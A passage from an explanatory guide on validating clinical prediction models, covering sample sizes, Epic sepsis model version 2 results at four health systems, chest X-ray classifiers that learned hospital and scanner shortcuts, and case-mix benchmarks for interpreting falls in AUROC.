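When a condition is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 cases whatever the exact prevalence. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew repeated samples from real patient data in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* and recommended at least 100 cases, ideally 200 or more.

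One hundred cases can still be too few for the other measures. Riley and colleagues calculated how many patients were needed to test a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating O/E precisely required 423 patients, the AUROC 347 and the net benefit up to 407, but the calibration slope required 949, including 408 who deteriorated. With only 100 cases (233 patients), the observed frequency at a given predicted risk varied by 0.20 to 0.25 between simulated studies, even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

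O/E also makes little sense for a score that is not a probability, such as version 2 of the Epic model. A hospital testing such a score should base the sample size on AUROC and on accuracy at the threshold. With 3,233 patients, 3% prevalence and a true AUROC of 0.85, Riley and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.89. That is too wide to reliably detect the typical loss of 0.03 to 0.05. Sensitivity would be even less certain. If the model flagged 60% of the 97 cases, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that hospitals use with a threshold.

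Counting scores instead of patients does not solve the problem, because scores from the same patient are correlated. Software that treats them as independent will produce confidence intervals that are far too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients when calculating the interval, as Do and colleagues did.

A hospital with 40 adult encounters a day would need about 12 weeks to collect 3,233 and nearly 11 months to collect 12,933. If it expects 5% of patients to have missing outcomes, it should collect about 5% more. A hospital with a fixed set of past records can instead calculate how precise its results will be from the number of records it has.

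Sample size calculations require a guess at the model's accuracy before anyone has measured it. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. A researcher can then choose a sample large enough to give, say, a 90% chance that the confidence interval will be as narrow as required.

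### Version 2 at four health systems

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 of its sepsis model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems right after each one switched it on. They included adults in the emergency department or on the wards who had at least one score from each version. They discarded scores recorded after the onset of sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, and set each site's threshold to flag 60% of cases.

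| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 academic | 1 academic | 6 academic and community | 1 safety-net |
| Test period | Nov 2024–Mar 2025 | Aug 2023–Feb 2025 | Aug–Sep 2024 | Oct 2023–Oct 2024 |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| AUROC by encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC by prediction, 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
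| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV by encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case, 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Each of the four health systems had over 1,300 cases, so chance explains little of the difference between them. Epic had told the researchers that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites. The AUROC range across the four health systems was three times as wide, and two of them had a higher AUROC than Epic's best site.

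The PPVs and specificities also roughly indicate the workload. The model would have flagged about 50 patients a day at Michigan, 70 across Emory's six hospitals, 14 at MetroHealth and 10 in Oregon, counting each patient once.

The last row counts every score above the threshold as an alert. Staff would have had to deal with or silence 21 to 35 of these alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The number was 24 to 69 with a four-hour window and 4 to 8 over the whole stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole-stay range is the relevant one for a hospital that adds flagged patients to a watch list. When they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most were still false.

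All four systems had used version 1 for their alerts. After the switch, the software kept calculating version 1 scores without showing them to staff, so the researchers could compare both models on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at 60% sensitivity, a PPV of 7% to 14%.

A hospital that already uses an alert should score the old and new models on the same patients, because performance can differ as much between hospitals as between models. Version 1 had a higher AUROC at its best site (0.84) than version 2 had at its worst (0.82), so someone comparing those two results from separate studies would have picked the wrong model.

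### Why hospitals cannot copy a threshold

Local training is one reason the thresholds in the table differ so much, but hospitals that use identical weights would still need different thresholds because their patients have different illnesses and stay for different lengths of time. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan, and so 93 chances to cross the threshold, but only 11 at MetroHealth.

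Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. Tufts used that threshold, and the model caught 62% of cases. At Michigan, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60%, since reaching 60% required a threshold as low as 14. At the other three systems, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alerts than the table implies.

A supplier's threshold is only a starting point. The hospital can calculate sensitivity and alerts per day at every threshold, then choose one that catches enough cases without producing more alerts than staff can answer. The threshold will tend to perform slightly better on the patients used to choose it than on new patients, so the team should check it on patients from a later period. The team also needs to choose the threshold again after retraining the model.

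### What the four-system test left open

Every site had trained version 2 on its own data before the test, so the study did not measure the model as Epic supplies it. Version 1 had fixed weights, so version 2's advantage over it may come partly from local training and partly from better design, and the study cannot separate the two.

The Tufts study partly fills this gap by testing the untrained version. The model's encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 is within the range of the four health systems, but its PPV of 14.5% is near the bottom. The two studies' methods differed, since the Tufts study used quick SOFA and, for patients with sepsis, considered only the eight hours before onset. The result suggests that the untrained model can rank patients reasonably well, but it comes from one regional system. It is still the more relevant result for a hospital too small to train version 2 on its own patients.

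Live alerts are the other main problem, because they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a Sepsis-3 case, which would raise the measured accuracy. They could also lower it, because an alert that led to early treatment and so prevented organ dysfunction would count as false.

Wong and colleagues point to the steady rate of sepsis and note that the sites replaced one alert with another without changing what staff did in response. Both points are fairly persuasive evidence against a change caused by version 2, but they do not rule out a steady influence from sepsis alerts of either version. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has never used a sepsis alert can avoid this problem by running a model silently before switching on its alerts.

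## Chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital

Anyone can read the list of inputs to a sepsis score and ask whether an antibiotic order belongs on it, but an image classifier's input is only a grid of pixels. Training adjusts millions of weights to reduce the error on labelled images, using any pattern that helps. Some of those patterns come from disease, while others are shortcuts, meaning features that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. On chest X-rays, many shortcuts reveal where and how staff took the picture.

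### How an X-ray reveals its origin

Radiographers put a small metal token at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of token varies between hospitals. Scanners from different makers produce images with different contrast and noise, and hospitals process and compress the files differently. Staff use portable machines for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so portable X-rays usually show sicker patients. A classifier can give every portable image a higher risk of pneumonia without using any information from the lungs.

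Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found such clues within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 41.1% of the portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A neural network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. The researchers later discovered that the wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images.

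### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources to test whether a pneumonia classifier would work outside the hospitals that supplied its training images.

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
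| X-rays with pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

Pneumonia was about 30 times as common in Mount Sinai's images as in those from Indiana or the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. This was partly because most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels also differed. Software labelled Mount Sinai's images from the radiologists' reports, and it counted an image as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

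The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held out 20% of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing and kept all the Indiana images for an external test. The table gives the AUROC of each network on each test set, with the internal results in bold.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
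|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

Three of the five comparisons between a network's internal AUROC and its AUROC at a hospital outside its training data showed a statistically significant loss: the NIH network at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at NIH, and the combined network at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks had AUROCs at Indiana that were 0.025 and 0.046 below their internal figures. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals were wide (0.64 to 0.81 and 0.67 to 0.84), and both results are compatible with no loss or with a larger loss than is typical.

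The most misleading figure is the combined network's AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. Its AUROC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every patient by the average prevalence at their hospital. This rule had an AUROC of 0.861 on the same pooled set.

With its threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the combined network, which had scored 0.931, wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test and 77% at Indiana.

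The combined network's AUROC of 0.815 at Indiana, however, is no loss compared with 0.805 and 0.733. It was also higher than that of either single-hospital network there, though the intervals overlap. In this case, pooling two very different hospitals mainly inflated the accuracy figure that a developer would publish.

### Why held-out images do not reveal the shortcut

An invented example shows how this inflation arises. A developer holds out 100 images from Hospital A, 40 of them with pneumonia, and 100 from Hospital B, 2 of them with pneumonia. A model that detects only the hospital gives every image from A a risk of 40% and every image from B a risk of 2%.

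There are 42 images with pneumonia and 158 without, which makes 6,636 pairs. In 3,920 pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from hospital A and the other from hospital B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 2,596 pairs, both images come from the same hospital and have the same score, so each pair counts as half a success. The AUROC is (3,920 + 1,298) / 6,636, or 0.79.

A second model uses only the lungs and has an AUROC of 0.75 at any hospital.

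| Test images | Model that detects only the hospital | Model that uses only the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from A and B together | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Held-out images from A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Held-out images from B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Images from a new Hospital C | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared the two models on the pooled images would choose the useless one. Holding out more images from A and B would not help, because they would carry the same clues. A calibration check would not help either, because the predicted risks match the observed frequencies exactly at both hospitals.

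The real networks could easily have used this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The tokens were an especially strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the network's 49 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

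A network that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use that ability to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, the researchers drew five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed. They trained a new network on each group.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
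|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed in prevalence, the better the network scored in the internal test. At Indiana, none of the four unbalanced groups produced a better network than the balanced one. This is the study's strongest evidence because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease and measured the effect. But the Indiana figures are based on 39 cases, so the gap between internal and external results is much more certain than the apparent decline within the last column.

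### COVID-19 images from two sources

In 2020, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on images of patients with the disease from one source and images of patients without it from another, so any feature that identified the source was a nearly perfect predictor of the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt and audited such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. DeGrave (2024) gives the study's full results in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*.

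The researchers assembled two datasets. The first imitated the published work by combining 408 images from a public collection of journal figures and other online pictures, 312 of them showing patients with COVID-19, with the 112,120 NIH images, which all predate the disease. The second combined 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals with 96,270 older images from one hospital. It should have been safer, because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain.

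A model trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. A model trained on the Spanish dataset had an AUROC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first dataset. The first model lost about half of its skill above chance, and the second lost about three-fifths. Using images from a single region did not solve the problem.

The researchers considered other explanations for the loss of accuracy. They trained nine more network designs, including three that other teams had built specifically for COVID-19, and all lost accuracy in the same way. Simpler models did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive might have had normal lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

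To find the shortcuts, the researchers used heat maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. These often highlighted the side markers, the image corners and the arrows that authors had drawn on their figures. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter an image until it resembled those from the opposite group. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

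Finally, they edited the images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted risk for the patient without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. They found the same pattern in a random sample of 20 images. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted risk, because the COVID-19 images tended to show them there.

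DeGrave concludes that only a minority of the models' accuracy came from signs of the disease. This is a judgement based on several experiments, none of which measured that share directly. In a further test that supports it, the researchers trained a model on COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 images from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. This model had about a twentieth as many training images as the one trained on the earlier Spanish dataset, but its AUROC on the first dataset was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the earlier model.

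### Hip fractures and the scanner

A shortcut can also come from the way a single health system handles its patients. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) explain how this happened with the hip fracture classifier from the Mount Sinai system, whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 on matched patients.

One study collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, and recorded 19 other facts about each one. Five described the patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the X-ray, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A network could predict all 19 from the image better than chance. It identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for fractures.

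The researchers also predicted fractures without the image, using only what staff knew, when they took the X-ray, about how the hospital had handled the patient. This gave an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. Doctors send patients with suspected fractures through the hospital by a different route, which leaves traces in the image.

To expose the shortcut, Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with the most similar image without a fracture. When they matched only on age and sex, the AUROC stayed at 0.76. It fell sharply when they also matched on the other facts about the patient, and again when they added those about the hospital. A developer who matched only on age and sex, as some do, would have missed the problem.

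This model was not well equipped to find fractures. It had only 572 fractures to learn from, and the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can hide a fine crack. They also reduced each image to ten numbers before fitting the classifier, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers.

A hip fracture classifier from the University of Adelaide kept its accuracy when Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching test on its results. The Adelaide researchers had trained it on emergency patients, 12% of whom had a fracture. Their software first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. The AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but it suggests that a model with enough detail and enough examples can find the disease itself.

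Shortcuts can mislead doctors even at their own hospital. A radiologist who sees a high risk score may raise their own estimate further because the patient is old and has just had a fall. If the model has already picked up those facts from the image, the radiologist counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score and the patient facts as if they were independent, which gave an AUROC of 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

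### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital, and some shortcuts keep working. In both of DeGrave's datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and the patients with COVID-19 were positioned in similar ways. A network could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 even on images from the other dataset. Part of the external AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore have come from shortcuts.

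Treatment also leaves marks on X-rays. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain through the chest wall, and the drain is far easier to see than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one.

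Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so this classifier could pass a test at a new hospital. But it would be least accurate in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has put in a drain. The antibiotic input in version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model caused a similar problem, because it raised the score after the doctor had acted.

### Tests a developer or hospital can run

**Separating the results by site** needs no new data. A hospital can ask the supplier for the AUROC at each hospital that contributed images, and for each scanner and department. In a local test, it can calculate the same figures for portable and fixed machines, and for patients with and without drains or other signs of treatment. A pooled AUROC well above all the separate ones is a warning but does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Zech's Mount Sinai network was trained without NIH images, yet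 its AUROC was higher on the pooled set (0.862) than at either hospital, probably because Mount Sinai's patients were visibly sicker.

The developer can train a classifier to identify the hospital or scanner from the X-ray and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common one. The classifier will probably succeed, which shows only that a diagnostic model could use the site as a shortcut. This becomes a serious concern if disease prevalence also differs between sites, which the developer can check with a table of cases by hospital.

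A developer can retrain the model on a sample in which every site has the same disease prevalence, as Zech and colleagues did, and see how far the internal AUROC falls. A hospital that can't retrain the model can balance the test set instead, by matching each image with the disease to one without it from the same scanner, department and type of patient. Badgeley and colleagues needed only 411 images for this test, but they also needed records of how staff had taken each one, which large public image collections usually lack.

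If the software accepts edited images, a hospital can hide or change part of an X-ray. For example, it can black out the lungs and run the model on what is left. The AUROC for pneumonia should then be close to 0.5. DeGrave describes another group's study in which COVID-19 models stayed accurate when given only the borders of the images.

Hiding a suspected shortcut is less informative than swapping it between images. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained their models on the central 75% of each image, which removed most of the text markers, accuracy at the new site did not improve. They suspect that the models had many overlapping clues and relied on the remaining ones. Swapping a marker between two images, with random patches as a control, tests one clue at a time. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays for this purpose.

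Some shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast, affect the whole image, so covering one region can't remove them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that can detect only one of these differences. If such a model can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, a disease classifier trained on that dataset could learn to use the same difference. The test found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection that computer scientists assembled. It found neither in three collections that medical professionals curated, though those could still contain shortcuts it doesn't test for.

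A model should be tested at a site it has not seen, on images with and without the disease taken on the same machines over the same period. Otherwise the model could tell the two groups apart by differences in machine or period rather than by signs of disease. DeGrave and Janizek give the same advice for training data in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The site also needs enough cases. Indiana's 39 cases were too few to settle two of Zech's five comparisons.

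### What heat maps can and cannot show

Suppliers of imaging software often display a heat map beside each result to show which parts of the image influenced it. The map can expose a crude shortcut, such as a pneumonia score that depends on the corner of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues got their first clues about the markers and shoulders from such maps.

A heat map that highlights the lungs is weak evidence that a model is sound. It shows which region affected the output but not which property of that region mattered. Scanner noise, contrast and sharpness are present in the lungs as well as at the edges of the image. Most regions of Zech's NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital, so a model could use the hospital as a shortcut while its heat map covered the chest.

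A saliency map that misses the disease may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the model does not use the diseased area. Editing the highlighted area and measuring the change in the model's score can help to show which explanation is right.

A heat map also describes only one image. DeGrave found that several teams had published COVID-19 models trained on badly confounded data, checked between one and three heat maps, and reported no sign of shortcuts. Reviewing a large random sample takes a lot of work and requires someone who knows what a radiologist would look for. A hospital should therefore use heat maps to identify possible shortcuts, then test for them by other means.

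### Large pretrained imaging models

Many newer imaging products start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a great many images without targeting a single diagnosis. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another developer can train a small classifier on the embeddings to detect a particular disease. If the embeddings contain information that identifies the scanner or the hospital, every classifier built on them can learn the same shortcut.

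Embeddings of chest X-rays often contain information about where the image was taken. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer from the embeddings, out of 15, with 86% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, with 47% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common. The accuracy for institutions is far below the near-perfect accuracy in Zech's study, but the task is harder with 37 institutions than with three.

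Models for other kinds of image have the same weakness. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five models that analyse scans of tissue slides. For four of them, the embeddings visibly grouped slides by scanner instead of by specimen, and measurements suggested that the fifth was affected too. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses prediction of the medical centre as a standard check on such models. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) draws on 17 public datasets and traces the failures of brain MRI models on new datasets to the way the models encode images from each dataset.

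There is less evidence that these clues change diagnoses. Pedersen and colleagues fitted small classifiers to the internal layers of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. For pneumothorax on NIH images, the AUROC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older study (0.940 and 0.770). Software had assigned the drain labels for images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected had a drain that the label missed. Errors like these could hide part of the gap, so the result doesn't show that pretraining has mostly solved the problem.

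Their comparison of scanners was also inconclusive. The Spanish test set had only 82 cases of pneumothorax, and just 4 of them came from one of the two manufacturers' scanners. The classifiers for both diseases were also overconfident, so a hospital could not rely on their predicted risks even where the AUROC was high.

Larger training sets may not remove shortcuts. Zech's combined network was trained on more images than either single-hospital network, but it could also improve its predictions more by recognising the hospital. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. The 2025 and 2026 studies examined models that researchers can download and probe. A hospital buying a closed product built on a foundation model usually can't inspect the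 embeddings, so it has to rely on tests that need only images and scores: separate results for each scanner and department, a matched test set and edited images.

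## Finding out why accuracy fell

A low AUROC in a local test can mean that the model's risk estimates are wrong for the hospital's patients, or that the estimates are right but the patients are harder to tell apart. A hospital that mistakes the second case for the first may reject a sound model or spend months trying to repair it.

### A correct model at two hospitals

Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups and predicts risks of 1%, 10% and 40% for them. Its predictions are correct for every group at two hospitals. The first is a general hospital with mostly low-risk patients. The second is a referral hospital, which takes patients other doctors send for specialist care, and few of them are low-risk.

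| Group | Predicted risk and true risk | General hospital: patients (cases) | Referral hospital: patients (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 800 (8) | 100 (1) |
| Middle | 10% | 150 (15) | 500 (50) |
| High | 40% | 50 (20) | 400 (160) |
| All | | 1,000 (43) | 1,000 (211) |

At the general hospital, there are 43 × 957 = 41,151 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without. The model ranks 30,420 of them correctly, and 8,961 are ties because both patients come from the same group. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (30,420 + 4,480.5) / 41,151, or 0.85.

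The referral hospital has 211 × 789 = 166,479 pairs, of which 92,790 are correct and 60,999 are ties, giving an AUROC of 0.74. The model's weights are the same and its predicted risks are still correct for every patient, but 37% of the pairs are now ties, compared with 22% at the general hospital.

The lower AUROC does not make the model less useful. If both hospitals alert staff to the high-risk group, the PPV is 40% at each. The alert catches 76% of cases at the referral hospital and 47% at the general one, but staff at the referral hospital have to assess 400 patients rather than 50.

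Suppose another referral hospital also has 100, 500 and 400 patients in the three groups, but their true risks are 5%, 20% and 30%. The model's predictions are wrong for all three groups, and its AUROC is 0.61. The predicted total of 211 cases is close to the 225 that occur, so checking the total would not reveal the errors. Both referral hospitals have an AUROC below the developer's 0.85, and neither can tell from the AUROC alone whether the model is at fault.

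### The case-mix benchmark

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate the two explanations. The one for AUROC is the value the model would have among the hospital's own patients if all its predicted risks were correct. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe how to calculate it:

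1. Calculate the model's predicted risk for each local patient.
2. Give each patient a simulated outcome, using the predicted risk as the chance of having the condition.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the predicted risks against the simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat the simulation at least 100 times and average the results.

The calculation uses no real outcomes, so the benchmark is 0.74 at both referral hospitals. At the first, the observed AUROC is also 0.74, so case mix explains the whole fall from 0.85. At the second, the observed AUROC is 0.61. Case mix explains 0.11 of that fall, and the model's errors explain the other 0.13.

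A model can also be wrong for a new hospital without its AUROC changing. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a hospital whose patients varied more than the developer's, which makes ranking easier, but where the model's input had a weaker effect on risk. The two changes cancelled out, so the AUROC was 0.92 at both places, but the benchmark was 0.96, which revealed the problem. In a second simulation, the patients varied less and the model was correct. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark fell with it.

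The researchers used these simulations to criticise a permutation test, which gives a single p-value for whether two groups of patients are similar enough to transfer the model from one to the other. The test flagged a problem in only 1% to 3% of samples when the model was wrong, but in 18% to 39% when it was right.

They also calculated a second benchmark by refitting the model's weights on the local patients. It approximates the best AUROC the same inputs could achieve there. If the refitted AUROC is well above the observed one, new weights would help. If the two are equal and both are below the case-mix benchmark, the inputs carry less information at this hospital than the model's weights imply, and new weights would not improve the ranking. This is true of the second referral hospital, because refitting would change the three risks but not their order.

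Nieboer and colleagues applied both benchmarks to a model that uses age, pupil reactions and a movement score to predict death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the training data and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. The table shows four of the 14.

| Study | Observed AUROC | Case-mix benchmark | Refitted AUROC | Likely explanation |
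|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Patients are more alike, and the model is sound |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | The weights are wrong for these patients |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | The weights are wrong, though the AUROC is no lower than before |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | The inputs predict death better here than the model assumes |

SLIN and SAP have almost the same AUROC, but a hospital should leave the model unchanged in a case like SLIN's and consider new weights in a case like SAP's. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance, especially in a small study.

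The case-mix benchmark requires predicted risks, so it does not work directly on a score such as version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The hospital would first have to convert scores into risks using the developer's data. If it used its own outcomes instead, the benchmark would match the observed AUROC whether or not the model had failed.

### Measuring how different the patients are

A hospital can also measure directly how much its patients differ from the developer's. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend doing this before looking at the model's accuracy. They combine the two sets of patients and fit a second model, the membership model, which uses at least the original model's inputs and the outcome to predict which set each patient belongs to. If the membership model's AUROC is near 0.5, the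 two groups are nearly indistinguishable. The higher the AUROC, the more they differ.

They tried this on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a D-dimer blood test. The patients used to develop the model came from general practice, and three other groups of patients served as external tests.

| | Developer's patients | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
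|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | General practice | General practice | General practice | Hospital |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| With a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of the diagnostic model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

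The calibration intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. It is the constant *a* in this equation, where *odds* means the risk divided by one minus the risk:

log(observed odds) = a + log(predicted odds)

A negative intercept means the predictions are too high. In test 1, the intercept of −0.52 multiplies the odds by e^−0.52, or 0.59, so a patient with a predicted risk of 22% had a true risk of about 14%.

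The patients in test 1 were almost the same as the developer's, so the test could show only that the result was reproducible. Debray and colleagues argue that good results there are weak evidence of how the model will perform at hospitals with different patients. Tests 2 and 3 are better evidence that the model works elsewhere, since their patients were clearly different from the developer's and the AUROC rose.

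Test 3 also shows the risk of relying on AUROC, because it had the highest AUROC even though the true odds of a clot were nearly twice the predicted odds. Only 52% of its patients had an abnormal D-dimer result, compared with 69% of the patients used to develop the model, so the model predicted fewer clots, but clots were slightly more common. Debray and colleagues think the model lacks an important predictor, and they stress that interpreting such a result takes clinical expertise.

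The membership model needs the developer's patient records, which few suppliers will share. More simply, the hospital can compare the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor between the developer's patients and its own. The linear predictor is the weighted sum that a logistic regression converts into a probability. A wider spread usually means a higher AUROC. The developer can publish both figures without releasing any records, and Debray and colleagues ask all developers to publish them.

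### Comparing similar patients

If a hospital's patients differ from the developer's, the hospital can compare the model's accuracy among similar patients in the two groups. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues do this in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* by giving more weight to patients who more closely resemble the developer's.

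In the three-group example, the first referral hospital has 100 low-risk patients and the general hospital had 800, so each low-risk patient at the referral hospital counts eight times. Each middle-risk patient counts 0.3 times and each high-risk patient 0.125 times. The weighted AUROC is 0.85, the same as at the general hospital, so the model is sound there. At the second referral hospital, the same weights raise the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.68, and the remaining gap of 0.17 is due to the model.

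The method is unreliable when the overlap is small. The weighted result at the first referral hospital depends heavily on 100 low-risk patients, only one of whom is likely to have the condition. If that patient had an unusually high or low score, the weighted AUROC would shift noticeably. Weighting also cannot correct for types of patients the hospital never sees.

Weighting for differences between patients sometimes explains very little of the drop in accuracy. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025), most models did worse when researchers moved them to a new hospital. The patients differed, but adjusting for those differences barely helped. At one hospital, models trained elsewhere did reasonably well, and one nearly matched the hospital's own model. The researchers concluded that readmission was easier to predict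 from that hospital's records. A good result at a new hospital can therefore be due more to the hospital's records than to the quality of the model.

### Scoring each patient's similarity

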